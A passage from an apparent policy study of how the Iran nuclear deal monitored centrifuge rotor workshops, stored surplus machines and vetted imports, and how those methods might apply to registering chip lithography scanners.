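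The duty covered only machines that Iran used to make rotors and bellows. Flow-forming machines also make rocket motor casings, and Iran did not have to declare one in a missile factory unless it was also used to make rotors. If the IAEA suspected undeclared rotor production, it first had to ask Iran for an explanation and could then request access. Iran had 14 days to satisfy the request. After that, the Joint Commission, the body of the deal's participants that settled disputes, had up to seven days to advise on a remedy, by the votes of at least five of its eight members, and Iran had three more days to comply. In those 24 days, a crew could unbolt a flow-forming machine and drive it away. Inspectors would then have little to find, because aluminium shavings on a workshop floor don't show that anyone made centrifuge parts there, whereas work with uranium leaves particles that can be detected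 long afterwards.

### What the machines do

Flow-forming turns a short, thick tube into a long, thin one. Workers slide a metal ring over a mandrel, a hard steel cylinder whose diameter sets the inside diameter of the finished tube. As the mandrel spins, rollers press on the metal and travel along it. The metal keeps its volume, so wall thickness times length stays nearly constant:

t₀L₀ ≈ t₁L₁.

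A ring 8 centimetres long with a 5-millimetre wall becomes a 40-centimetre tube, the length of an IR-1 tube, with a 1-millimetre wall. The tube has no welded seam, which would be a weak point at high speed. The method works for the aluminium of IR-1 rotors and for maraging steel. To make a metal bellows, workers form a ridge around a short, thin steel tube.

A filament-winding machine makes carbon-fibre tubes by laying resin-soaked fibre onto a turning mandrel from a carriage that moves back and forth. Fibre that runs almost straight around the tube holds it together as it spins, and fibre at a shallower angle to the axis stiffens it against bending. Workers then harden the resin in an oven and pull out the mandrel.

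Because each hardening tube occupies a mandrel, the number of mandrels limits a winding workshop's output. With six mandrels and one oven cycle a day, a workshop could make at most 1,800 tubes in 300 working days, enough for 900 IR-2m centrifuges at two tubes each. Inspectors can also guess the centrifuge model from the mandrel, since an IR-1 tube is 10.5 centimetres wide and an IR-2m tube 17. *Appendix B to Part 110*, an export list of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a centrifuge rotor as a thin-walled cylinder between 7.5 and 65 centimetres in diameter. Inspectors would have reason to ask about an undeclared mandrel in that range.

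According to the same list, makers have to hold rotor parts to very close tolerances to keep the spinning assembly balanced. A rotor workshop therefore also needs measuring and balancing machines. Iran did not have to declare those under paragraph 80.2, probably because so many other factories own them.

### How inspectors check that a machine made only declared parts

Inspectors need a description of the declared part to judge what a machine is making. The Joint Commission agreed on one on 14 January 2016, two days before the deal took effect. The text appears in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017), the French edition of a set of the Commission's decisions. For each of the eight centrifuge types in the deal, Iran had to fill in a form with the length of the rotor assembly, the inside diameter and material of the tubes, the number and material of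 the bellows, the size of the casing and the estimated output. Only for the IR-1 did it also have to give the length of each tube.

Iran was allowed no deviation on the IR-1, because it had long built that model to fixed specifications. For the other types, Iran could depart from its own figures by 2 per cent in the tube's inside diameter and 5 per cent in the rotor's length. On a tube 17 centimetres wide, 2 per cent is about 3 millimetres. For any larger change, Iran had to give the Joint Commission full information and get its approval. The form soon covered only part of what Iran was developing. In November 2019 Iran gave the IAEA a list of 15 centrifuge types at its pilot plant in Natanz, seven more than the form included.

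The IAEA keeps its camera plans confidential, but the general method is well known. Inspectors first visit the workshop, record the serial number of each machine and measure the mandrels. They then fix cameras in tamper-evident housings so that the pictures cover the machine, the mandrel rack and the door. The cameras take still pictures at intervals and store them with the time. If making a tube takes d minutes and the camera takes a picture every s minutes, the chance of catching the work in at least one picture is

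P = min(1, d/s).

A camera that takes a picture every five minutes always records a ten-minute job, but one that takes a picture every half hour records it only one time in three. Even with the slower camera, a workshop that made 50 secret tubes would have almost no chance of avoiding every picture, since (2/3)⁵⁰ is about two in a billion. This assumes that the workers can't predict when the camera takes pictures. If they could, they could fit a short job between two pictures, so inspectors have reason to vary the interval.

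Seals save much of this effort. If a workshop won't use a machine for six months, an inspector can seal its moving parts, or lock the mandrels in a cabinet and seal the door. If the seal is intact, nobody has to review pictures of the idle machine. Iran also agreed to electronic seals that could send their status to inspectors elsewhere on the same nuclear site.

Inspectors use software to pick out the pictures in which something moved, then count the working cycles. Suppose they find 320 cycles on a flow-forming machine over a quarter, and Iran declares 300 good tubes and 20 rejects. The inspectors put a number on each good tube and look for the rejects in the scrap. If they find only 12, they go back to the pictures of the door to look for the missing eight. Cameras cannot show the alloy or the exact wall thickness, so inspectors also have to measure some tubes by hand.

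### What the IAEA found between 2016 and 2021

The monitoring ran from January 2016 to February 2021. A later IAEA report names the workshops because Israeli and American strikes hit them in June 2025. Iran made and tested advanced rotors at the Tehran Research Center and centrifuge components at Karaj, west of the capital. It had another manufacturing workshop at Isfahan.

The most informative finding concerned raw material. A spinning thin-walled tube pulls on itself with a stress of ρv², where ρ is the density of the wall and v its speed. The tube bursts when that stress exceeds the strength of the material, σ, so its top speed is

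v = √(σ/ρ).

The aluminium in the IR-1 is an alloy called 7075, according to Voûte and Lincy. It has a strength of about 500 megapascals and a density of 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, so a rotor made of it would fail at a wall speed of roughly 420 metres a second. A rotor made of a carbon-fibre composite with a strength of 1,600 megapascals and a density of 1,600 kilograms per cubic metre could in theory reach 1,000. Designers stay well below these limits, but better fibre still allows a faster and more productive centrifuge of the same shape, which would look the same as the old one on camera.

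The Joint Commission's decision of January 2016 put the rotor material under control. While paragraph 61 applied, Iran had to set aside stores in its rotor workshops only for rotor material. The IAEA sealed and monitored these stores, and tested the specifications of each batch before it went in. For composites, Iran had to state the breaking strength and the stiffness relative to weight. When Iran bought material through the deal's procurement channel, the IAEA was to test it abroad and keep it under seal until it reached the store. Iran could also use its own material if inspectors had sampled it and kept it under control until workers made it into tubes.

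On 26 September 2019 the IAEA reported a departure from this system. Two days earlier its inspectors had verified that Iran was making rotor tubes with "some carbon fibre that was not subject to continuous Agency containment and surveillance measures". The agency added that the manufacturing process for tubes and bellows remained under continuous monitoring. In its February 2021 report, it repeated the finding without the word "some" and confirmed that inspectors had seen the practice continuing on 15 February.

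The IAEA cited the Joint Commission's decision in a footnote and did not call the use of the fibre a breach. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) listed the use of fibre outside surveillance as a violation of both the deal and the decision of January 2016. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal. Its reading seems right, since fibre that nobody was watching satisfied neither of the two permitted routes. But Iran was acting openly, as President Hassan Rouhani had announced on 5 September that it would drop all its research commitments within days. The monitoring documented an open breach quickly and precisely, but it is unclear how well it would have worked against a secret one.

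The inspectors could still count the tubes by watching Iran wind them, but they had lost a second check, which was to compare the number of tubes with the amount of fibre issued to make them. A carbon-fibre tube 17 centimetres wide, 60 centimetres long and 1 millimetre thick weighs about half a kilogram, of which perhaps two-thirds is fibre, so 340 kilograms of fibre should make about 1,000 tubes. If the store had issued that much and the workshop could show only 900 tubes, some 34 kilograms would need an explanation, such as trimmings. Once Iran had fibre from an unwatched source, it could have supplied a second winding machine elsewhere without any shortage appearing in the records.

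By February 2021 the IAEA had also verified, by tracking parts from the workshop to the centrifuge hall, that Iran was using its declared machines for both permitted work and work beyond the deal. The cascades it listed as outside the deal's limits included one of 119 IR-4 centrifuges and one of 133 IR-6 centrifuges. It also reported that Iran had spun three IR-4 centrifuges at once for 90 days, without uranium, at the Tehran centre, and that since 24 January Iran had been running such tests in a workshop at Natanz where the deal did not allow them.

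In the same period, on 23 January 2021, inspectors verified that Iran had begun to make metal bellows for the IR-6, for testing only. Iran planned to reinforce them with carbon fibre. It needed approval for the change to metal if it had entered "composite" for the IR-6's bellows on the Joint Commission's form. The published form is blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. According to Iran Watch, Iran's atomic energy organisation later showed the metal bellows in a video, but inspectors already knew of them.

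### What watching production adds to a count

Without workshop monitoring, an inventory depends on the state's own count of the parts it has made. Monitoring lets inspectors check that count against a separate tally of machine cycles. They can also see a change of design or a new source of material before it appears in a finished centrifuge. Counting alone would not have revealed a tube wound from unmonitored fibre, because it would have looked like any other tube on the list.

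Inspectors also learn how fast a state could expand. Two states might each declare 4,000 tubes, but one might own two mandrels and the other 40. Inspectors could see that difference only in the workshop records. The second state could build a much larger plant within a year of leaving an agreement.

Monitoring has to follow the machines when they move. On 19 January 2022 Iran, which had been making rotor tubes and bellows at Karaj, told the IAEA that it intended to make them at a new location in Isfahan. Inspectors put cameras in the new workshop only five days later, on 24 January, according to *Iran plans to move centrifuge parts production from Karaj to Isfahan* (2022) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. By then, however, Iran was withholding the recordings. The transfer was easy to follow because the IAEA already knew about the machines. It would not have been told about the move of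 a flow-forming machine that Iran had bought second-hand and never declared.

### Foreign makers and Chinese makers

Iran's centrifuge workshops and enrichment plants were under the same government. But most countries buy their scanners from ASML or, for some immersion machines, from Nikon of Japan. An agreement could therefore place its observers with the sellers, in countries that may have little reason to hide a machine for a customer abroad.

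Monitoring scanner production at ASML would take little equipment, since the company sells only three or four EUV and immersion scanners a week. One small team could attend the final test of each machine, record the serial numbers of its main modules and seal the crates. Cameras make sense in a workshop that makes hundreds of small parts, but would be wasteful at this pace. Such a team could also have determined whether ASML had ever built a machine off its books, a question in the 2026 dispute that a count of known scanners leaves open.

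In China's own programme, the maker and the user are again under one government. The prototype EUV machine that Reuters described in December 2025 was in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and took up most of a factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not yet printed a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China already makes a few immersion scanners a year. No foreign seller has a list of them, so only monitoring inside China could confirm a declaration.

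A register would also need a rule for when a prototype counts as a scanner. Under paragraph 43 of the annex, Iran could design new centrifuges on computers, even at universities. For ten years, it needed the Joint Commission's approval before building a prototype of any such design for mechanical testing. The equivalent threshold for a scanner might be the first time engineers run a light source and projection optics together, roughly the stage the Shenzhen machine had reached. If machines counted only once they had printed commercial chips, a state could own several nearly finished scanners and declare none.

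The closest equivalents to Iran's winding and flow-forming machines are those that make the optics. An EUV mirror begins as a block of glass that hardly expands when it warms. Technicians polish it, remove the last high spots with a beam of ions, and coat it with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon that reflect EUV light. Throughout, they use light waves to compare the surface with a reference element made for that one mirror design. Like a mandrel, this element fixes the shape, so a workshop needs a different one to make a different mirror. Telescope makers and research laboratories also use ion-beam machines and coating chambers, but the reference elements for a scanner's mirrors have no other users.

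### Four tests for a component

A component is worth monitoring if it meets four conditions. The first two, that it is indispensable and has little other use, already explain the choice of rotor tubes. It must also be hard to make, so that few workshops need monitoring and a hidden one would take years to set up. Finally, it must be countable, which means that each unit stays identifiable after repairs and that inspectors should be able to tell from the number of units how many machines can run.

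Rotor tubes meet all four criteria, though they became easier for Iran to make as its industry improved. Bellows do not, because short centrifuges don't use them.

| Component | Indispensable | Hard to make | Little other use | Countable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV projection optics | Yes | Yes; Zeiss is the only commercial maker | Yes | Yes, one set per scanner |
| Immersion projection optics | Yes | Yes; Zeiss and Nikon, and whoever supplies China's new machines | Yes | Yes, one set per scanner |
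| EUV light source | Yes, but one source might serve several scanners | Yes | Mostly | Poorly |
| Immersion light source | Yes | Less so; at least two established makers | No | Fairly well |
| Wafer stage | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, usually two per ASML scanner |

Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML holds a minority stake, makes the projection optics for ASML's machines. A short calculation shows why nobody else does so for EUV. By a common rule in optics, the Maréchal criterion, an image stays sharp if the errors in the light wave add up to less than a fourteenth of the wavelength. For EUV light that is a little under 1 nanometre for the whole system. A bump on a mirror delays the light by twice its own height, because the light travels down to the surface and back. Standard EUV optics have six mirrors, and independent errors add up as the square root of their number, so the average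 error on each mirror has to stay below about

13.5 / (14 × 2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres.

That is about the width of an atom, across glass that may be tens of centimetres wide, and the real requirement is tighter. A finished set is useful only in a scanner.

Light sources would be a worse part to count. In ASML's EUV machines, the tin droplets and the mirror that collects their light wear out or get dirty, and engineers keep replacing parts, so it is hard to say when an old source becomes a new one. The driving laser, from the German firm Trumpf, belongs to a family of lasers that cut steel. A count of sources might also fail to limit the number of scanners, because one source of a different kind could supply ten of them. Researchers at Japan's KEK laboratory and at Tsinghua University in Beijing have studied particle accelerators that would produce EUV light for several scanners at once.

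Immersion scanners use argon fluoride lasers, chiefly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and from Gigaphoton of Japan. Older dry scanners use the same kind of laser, and eye surgeons use small ones to reshape corneas. Inspectors could exclude the surgical lasers by their low power, but they could not exclude the dry scanners' lasers that way.

Wafer stages, which carry the wafer under the optics, nearly qualify as a main component to count. They must accelerate hard and still stop within about a nanometre of the right place. ASML develops its own, and the Beijing company U-Precision has worked on them for Chinese scanners. But inspection tools and other chip-making machines also need precise stages, and ASML shares stage modules between scanner models. A register could still list stages as a second check on the optics, just as a count of bellows supports a count of rotor tubes.

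Projection optics are thus the only component that passes all four tests, though they may not stay hard to make. If one Chinese institute learns to make good EUV mirrors, others can learn from it, and the list of workshops to watch will grow. The carbon-fibre rule suggests that inspectors could also register the glass blanks, test them and keep them in a sealed store. If each set of optics needs six mirrors, 60 blanks issued from the store can make at most ten sets, fewer if some crack. Blanks are easier to track than fibre because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them. But makers of telescopes and satellites buy the same types of glass, and a state could divert a few large blanks from a telescope project, as Iran could have diverted fibre bought for aircraft.

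A hidden optics workshop would leave no more trace than a hidden rotor workshop, but it would be harder to clear out. A flow-forming machine stands on an ordinary factory floor, while the instruments that measure EUV mirrors need vacuum chambers and vibration-isolated foundations. The owner might remove the instruments within 24 days but would struggle to disguise the building.

### Trade secrets

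Chip-equipment makers would object that cameras in their workshops would expose trade secrets. A competitor can learn a great deal from the order of polishing steps and the time a mirror spends in each machine. Inspectors come from many countries, and somebody could copy or steal their recordings. China would also object on national security grounds, since its programme exists to escape foreign export controls and its engineers would expect any picture to help tighten them.

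Iran had similar reasons to refuse. Its centrifuge designs were secret too, and pictures of its workshops could have helped an attacker choose targets. It accepted cameras in return for sanctions relief. The same approach would work for China only if a treaty offered it something of comparable value. Zeiss, a German company, would get nothing from the bargain, so its government would have to require the monitoring by law or pay for it.

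Inspectors could monitor the workshop without filming the process, by watching the store where the blanks arrive and the door through which the finished optics leave. With 50 sets of optics a year and six mirrors in each, about 300 mirrors would pass the door, or roughly one every working day. Inspectors would count and number the mirrors and seal each finished set, but they would not learn how long each step took. The carbon-fibre finding of 2019 concerned what went into the workshop, so watching the store would have been enough to detect that kind of change.

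To limit what leaves the site, inspectors could review the recordings there, on a computer with no network connection, and keep them in a cabinet that neither side can open alone. After the sabotage at Karaj in 2021, Iran and the IAEA jointly sealed the remains of a destroyed camera and the three other cameras from the workshop (IAEA, 2021). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had also agreed that Iranian officials could examine the cameras if inspectors were present. A scanner agreement could let the host take apart a sample of the cameras before they are installed, which would be a better time to look for hidden transmitters.

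Together these arrangements answer most of the objection for a plant that makes optics and ships them elsewhere. They work less well if the same building is used to polish the mirrors, assemble the scanner and print the wafers, because a finished set of optics would never pass the outer door. Inspectors would then have to go in and count the sets on the scanners, or the host would have to move final assembly to a separate hall with a door that inspectors could watch.

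## Storage, replacement and limits on installed machines

Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed when it began carrying out the deal, and it agreed to keep 6,104 in place, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It did not have to destroy the other 13,000 or so. Monitoring the workshops could show that Iran was not adding machines, but it could not stop Iran from restarting the ones it already had. The deal therefore needed separate rules for the centrifuges that Iran had but was not allowed to run.

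### The limits

The main limits are in the first annex to the UN Security Council's resolution:

| What the annex limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant | 5,060, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044, in one wing, without uranium | 15 years |
| Stored centrifuges | Could leave the store only to replace failed or damaged ones | 15 years |
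| New IR-1 centrifuges | None unless the spare stock fell to 500 or below | 10 years |
| New IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges | Up to 200 of each a year, without rotors | From the end of year 8 to the end of year 10 |

Paragraph 27 also required Iran to leave the Natanz cascades "in their current configurations". A limit on numbers alone would have allowed Iran to connect the same machines in more stages to reach a higher enrichment.

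At Fordow, an underground site near Qom, Iran could keep six cascades of 174 centrifuges each. Two were to produce stable isotopes, which are not radioactive and are used in medicine and industry. The other four were to stand idle. The limit of 1,044 included idle machines, so Iran could not install more by switching some off. Under paragraph 49, the 696 idle centrifuges also served as spares for the 348 that made isotopes.

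Paragraph 62 set the rule for new IR-1 machines. If the stock of spares, S, fell to 500 or below, Iran could resume production "up to the average monthly crash rate", c, but could not take the stock above 500. On a plain reading, it could then make at most

min(c, 500 − S)

machines a month. With 480 spares and 14 crashes a month, it could make 14. With 300 spares it could still make only 14, which would replace its losses but not rebuild the stock.

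### The store in Hall B

Iran had to store the surplus centrifuges in Hall B of the Natanz plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring. Paragraph 29 also required Iran to store the pipework, valves, pressure gauges and frequency inverters from the dismantled cascades there. A centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without this equipment, so storing it gave inspectors a second set of objects to watch.

In the first weeks after 18 October 2015, Iran removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges from Hall A at Natanz, about 147 a day, along with 160 of the more powerful IR-2m machines. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* attributes these figures to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that the Natanz surplus was in the store and that Iran was within both limits. Iran had another year to finish clearing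 Fordow, and the IAEA (2017) verified on 15 January 2017 that it had done so.

At 147 a day, Iran could move 13,000 machines in 88 days. Reinstalling them would take longer, because crews have to connect each one without leaks and bring it up to speed. But Hall B was a poor place to store them if the aim was to gain time, because it was part of the enrichment plant, and under paragraph 53 Iran was to start installing infrastructure for IR-8 centrifuges there after the tenth year. A storage site far from any enrichment hall would have made a return slower and easier to detect.

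While the monitoring lasted, inspectors followed even small movements. In 2016 Iran took two IR-1 rotors from storage to a declared workshop to test them for isotope work, and the IAEA verified that the tests began on 7 June. At Fordow in August 2018, the IAEA counted 1,044 centrifuges: 1,020 in the six cascades, five in a separate layout, one on its own and 18 in storage at the site.

### How replacement worked

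IR-1 centrifuges break often, so the deal let Iran replace broken machines one for one with stored machines of the same type. The IAEA's quarterly reports show that Iran had taken none for Natanz by May 2016. The reports then list 96 in September 2016, 48 in November 2016, 124 in February 2017 and 48 in June 2017. For 2018 they list 20 in February, none in May, 34 in August and 33 in November, and for 2019 none in February and 52 in May.

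These eleven reports record 455 replacements, an average of 41 a quarter, which is less than 1 per cent of the machines at Natanz. The store was far larger than Iran needed. If it held 10,000 IR-1 machines, the stock would have taken more than 50 years to fall to 500 at that rate, so it never fell low enough to trigger the rule on new production. Iran built no IR-1 centrifuges as replacements in this period, according to the IAEA.

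The reports also confirm that Iran kept to the limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz throughout. That limit was easy to check, because inspectors could enter the plant every day and count the machines in each cascade. It was harder to check whether each machine removed from the hall had really failed.

Suppose Iran reports in one quarter that 50 centrifuges have failed, but only ten have. If inspectors accept the report, 50 machines leave the store to replace them:

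| | Before | After a true report | After a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed at Natanz | 5,060 | 5,060 | 5,060 |
| In the store | 10,000 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Declared as failed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Actually failed | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Working, but in neither place | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The first three rows are the same whether the report is true or false, so counting the machines in the hall and the store would not reveal the 40 working machines. After four such quarters Iran would have 160, almost enough for a cascade of 164. A figure of 50 would not look suspicious, since the real figures ranged from 0 to 124. If the spare stock had ever fallen to 500, the false reports would have raised the crash rate and therefore the number of new machines Iran could make.

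Paragraph 30 of the annex required the IAEA to confirm "through the established practice" that a centrifuge had failed or was damaged before Iran removed it. The annex does not describe that practice. Confirmation should come first because inspectors can test a centrifuge while it still has power and vacuum. After it is disconnected, they can only look at it, and somebody could swap it for a broken one on the way out. A shattered rotor is easy to confirm, but a worn bearing is harder because the machine may still run for a while, and an operator could have good reasons to replace it early.

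The inventory of parts was a second obstacle. The 40 working machines contain 160 rotor tubes and 120 bellows, which stay on the list until Iran accounts for them. Iran would have had to pass off other scrap as these parts. The paragraphs on replacement don't specify what should happen to a failed machine. The simplest safeguard would have been to have an inspector watch workers cut up its rotor.

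### Removing rotors, filling pipes and building machines without rotors

Paragraph 41 let Iran keep one surplus IR-1 cascade in place at the Natanz pilot plant, instead of moving it to Hall B, if it made the cascade inoperable. Workers took out the rotors and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling, and injected epoxy resin into the pipes that carry gas in and out. The IAEA verified the result in January 2016.

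Removing the rotors takes away the part that is hardest to make, but workers can put them back if they get hold of them again, so this measure depends on inspectors knowing where the rotors are. Hardened resin blocks the pipes, which are easier to make than rotors, but nobody can flush it out. A crew would have to cut out the old pipes and fit new ones, and a visiting inspector would notice. Iran similarly filled the openings in the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, and inspectors could verify that the vessel was no longer usable.

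Paragraph 63 applied the first method to new machines, which Iran had to keep in a monitored store above ground at Natanz. In the two years when it could build IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges only without rotors, Iran could have made up to 400 of each. This production would have let its workshops keep working while the IR-1 limit still applied. It would also have made secret rotors more useful, because Iran would have needed only rotors to complete the machines. Based on Iran's claims about their output, the 800 completed centrifuges would have had about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s.

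### The stored machines after 2019

Iran began to undo these measures in September 2019. In a letter dated 8 September, it told the IAEA that it would "reinstall the piping at two R&D lines" (Press TV, 2019). The deal had required it to remove pipework from such lines at the pilot plant. In early February 2021, the IAEA's *Iran Adds More IR-1 Centrifuges to Natanz* (2021) reported that Iran was adding IR-1 machines at Natanz.

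By November 2022 Iran was running nearly 7,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had thousands more unused in storage, according to Iran Watch. It had also installed nearly 2,700 IR-2m machines. Some of these probably came from Hall B, but Iran made many others after it stopped observing the limits. Machines left in their cascades were easier to restart than those in storage. At Fordow, where the IR-1 cascades had stayed in place, Iran was using them to enrich uranium again in 2021.

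Shortly before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA had verified 125 cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges in all (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). That is more than Iran had before the deal, and many were better machines. The strikes damaged all three enrichment plants, including the one that contains Hall B. In a letter of January 2026, the IAEA wrote that Iran had still not reported on the condition of the sites (IAEA, 2026). The agency's board asked for information on the stock of centrifuges as well as the uranium (IAEA, 2026), but it is unclear how many of the stored machines still exist.

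### What "decommissioned" can mean for a scanner

According to Jacobs, ASML's 2026 document listed 26 EUV scanners as decommissioned. Jacobs does not explain the term, which could mean that the owner destroyed the scanner, stored it or stripped it for parts. A register would have to treat these cases differently.

If the owner destroyed the machine, inspectors would need to check it only once. They would watch workers break the projection optics, which identify the scanner in the register, and would then close the entry. Drilling through the mirrors or lenses would be enough, since nobody can repair them to the accuracy that printing requires. Photographs and a scrap dealer's receipt would be weaker evidence, because they could be for another machine's frame.

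A scanner in storage stays on the register and needs a seal and occasional visits, as the centrifuges in Hall B did. If the owner strips it, the register should list each numbered module separately, because the optics may end up in another scanner as replacements, the light source on a shelf and the wafer stages back at ASML. The register should avoid the word "decommissioned", which would describe only the frame of a stripped scanner and which an owner could apply to a machine that would work again within a few months.

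### Which part to remove

A part removed to disable a scanner should be hard to replace, small enough to lock away and easy to identify. Projection optics meet these conditions best, as rotors do for centrifuges. Light sources are less suitable because an owner could claim that a missing one was away for repair.

ASML does not seem to have published how long it takes to reinstall projection optics. Refitting one module to an installed machine should take less than the six months needed for a full installation of ASML's newest EUV model. It would probably take a few weeks to a few months, because engineers have to realign the optics, restore the vacuum and print test wafers. These engineers would normally come from ASML, which gives inspectors another source of warning, but a state that makes its own scanners would have its own engineers.

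Owners would object that removing the optics could damage them. For a pause of a few weeks, inspectors could instead seal the power supply and the shutter that lets light into the machine. A software lock would be faster, but an inspector can't see whether it is on, and whoever holds the key can lift it in minutes. For a halt of several years, the risk of damage would be worth taking. The optics could go back to their maker in a sealed container, much further from the factory than Hall B was from the cascades.

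Filling the pipes with resin would hinder a scanner less than a centrifuge cascade, because the pipes that bring cooling water and gases to a scanner are ordinary factory equipment. A contractor could replace them long before engineers had finished work on the optics. The resin could still be a useful visible sign that a building was out of use.

A rule like paragraph 63 could let a state build scanner frames, stages and light sources while it waited for permission to fit the optics. The state's manufacturers would keep their workforce, but the finished bodies would let the state expand faster. Such a rule would be safe only if inspectors also monitored the workshops that make optics.

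### Resale, refurbishment and relocation

Iran's surplus centrifuges went to a single storage site and could leave only as replacements. There is a second-hand market for lithography scanners, at least for immersion models, and a ban on resale would be costly for factories that make simple chips. Resale could be allowed if a register recorded each sale in stages.

Suppose a factory sells an immersion scanner to a company in another city. It gives notice before anyone dismantles the machine. Inspectors read the numbers on the optics and other main modules, seal the optics crate, and change the machine's entry to "in transit", with the date it is due. The buyer reports the delivery, and inspectors check the seal and the numbers before engineers unpack the crate. If the crate is late, inspectors can start looking for it before anyone has time to install the machine. A centrifuge could be moved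 from Hall B into a cascade much faster than a scanner could be installed.

Refurbishment is harder to track because the machine that leaves a workshop may contain parts of several others. The register could treat the refurbisher as a store with its own balance. If a refurbisher bought five old scanners and sold four, it would have to show the fifth set of optics on a shelf or prove that the set was destroyed. The new entry for each scanner would list the serial numbers of its modules and link each one to the machine it came from.

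A company may also move a scanner between two of its own factories, in which case there is no buyer to send a matching report. Under paragraph 31, Iran could install centrifuges only at the places named in the deal. A scanner agreement could likewise name the approved buildings and require notice of any move between them. Installing a scanner anywhere else would then be a breach, even if the total number of scanners was still correct.

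### How a limit on scanners could be written

A limit modelled on the Iranian one might allow the state to keep no more than 40 immersion scanners installed for ten years, all of listed models and in listed buildings. A scanner would count as installed once its projection optics were in the frame, whether or not it was running. All other sets of optics would remain under seal in a named store. A replacement could leave the store only after inspectors had confirmed the failure and taken charge of the failed optics.

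The rule about idle machines follows the Fordow limit, which also counted idle centrifuges. The list of models serves the same purpose as the deal's restriction to IR-1 centrifuges. Without the list, a state could replace 40 old scanners with 40 much faster ones. For the same reason, an upgrade would have to count as a change of model.

False reports of failure would matter more with scanners than with centrifuges. One extra IR-1 adds about 0.02 per cent to the 5,060 at Natanz, but one extra scanner adds 2.5 per cent to a limit of 40. Suppose the owner reports that a lens in one scanner has cracked, receives a replacement and moves the old machine to a warehouse. The factory still has 40 scanners, but the owner has 41 that work. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm every failure. They could ask the owner to expose a test wafer, examine the optics and compare the results with the log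 kept by the maker's engineers. The log for an ASML scanner comes from a company in another country, but the maker of a Chinese scanner might share the owner's interest in the false report.

Scanners also need a different limit on spares. Iran's 500 spares would have equalled about a tenth of the machines at Natanz, and the same share of 40 scanners is four. But engineers can repair a scanner by replacing modules, so a factory rarely needs a whole machine in reserve. The limit could allow a few spare modules but no spare optics or complete scanners. If a set of optics failed, production would suffer while the owner waited for the maker to supply a new one. A state that relied on its own new, less dependable scanners would probably refuse that condition. It could instead keep one or two spare sets of optics under seal, and the limit should then treat them as scanners it could install within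 a few months.

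## Imported equipment: Iran's procurement channel and scanner export licences

Most countries would have to import those spare optics, just as they import the scanners. Iran made its own rotors, but its workshops still needed foreign aluminium, carbon fibre and machine tools. The deal set up a separate system for buying them, the procurement channel. This channel resembles the usual scanner sale more closely than the monitoring of rotor workshops does, because the seller and the buyer were in different countries.

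### How a sale to Iran went through

The rules are in section 6 of the deal's fourth annex, which the UN Security Council attached to its resolution. They covered goods on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The first list contains items made specially for nuclear work, such as rotor tubes and complete centrifuges, and the second contains dual-use goods, including high-strength aluminium, carbon fibre and flow-forming machines. The rules also applied to related training, finance and services, and to anything else that the exporting state thought could help Iran break the deal.

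If a German company wanted to sell carbon fibre to Iran's atomic energy organisation, only the German government could apply, by sending a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to the Joint Commission. The proposal had to name the seller, the buyer, the goods and the place where Iran would use them, and an Iranian authority had to sign an end-use certificate.

The Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group then reviewed the proposal. Iran and the six powers each had a seat, and the EU's High Representative coordinated the group without a vote. If the goods were for nuclear work, the coordinator also sent the proposal to the IAEA. Members had 20 working days to approve or reject it, and any of them could ask for ten more. If nobody objected within 30 working days, the group recommended approval.

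One objection could stop a sale. Two members could refer the proposal to the full Joint Commission, but it decided by consensus, so the objector could block it again. The Commission had to send its recommendation to the Security Council within 35 working days, or within 45 if the proposal had been referred. The recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto that resolution, and all five sat in the working group, so the Council was very unlikely to overturn a recommendation. The whole process could take up to 50 working days, or about ten weeks.

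### Who could check the goods, and for how long

After delivery, the right to check depended on the type of goods:

| Goods | Approval before the sale | Who could check the end use |
|---|---|---|
| Items made specially for nuclear work | Yes | The IAEA, which Iran had to admit to the place of intended use |
| Dual-use goods | Yes | The exporting state, with experts from the Joint Commission if it asked for them |
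| Most equipment and fuel for light-water reactors | No, but the exporter had to notify the Council within ten days | The exporting state, which had to secure the right to check |

Iran therefore accepted the checks as a condition of buying. But the goods easiest to misuse were in the second row, where the checks depended on the exporting state, which had an interest in the sale and might know little about centrifuges. If Iran bought a flow-forming machine for a car factory, the seller's government could visit the factory, but section 6 gave the IAEA no right to visit.

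The approval requirement was to last ten years from 18 October 2015. It could have ended earlier if the IAEA had concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, in which case exporters would have had to give only ten working days' notice. The rotor inventory would have run until 2036, so for about its last ten years Iran could have bought aluminium and machine tools from any country whose own laws allowed the sale, while inspectors were still counting rotors.

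The channel ended in late September 2025, three weeks before it was due to expire, because the older UN sanctions returned. The resolution allowed any participant to restore them by reporting serious non-compliance. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so in August, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

### How much Iran used it

Few sales went through the procurement channel. The UN secretary-general counted 16 proposals in its first 17 months, to June 2017. The Joint Commission reported that three states had made ten of these in the latest half-year (UN Security Council, 2017). In 2018 it reported 13 proposals, again from three states (UN Security Council, 2018), and its next report to the council listed five from a single state.

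| Period | Proposals | Approved or recommended for approval | Withdrawn | Recommended for refusal | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
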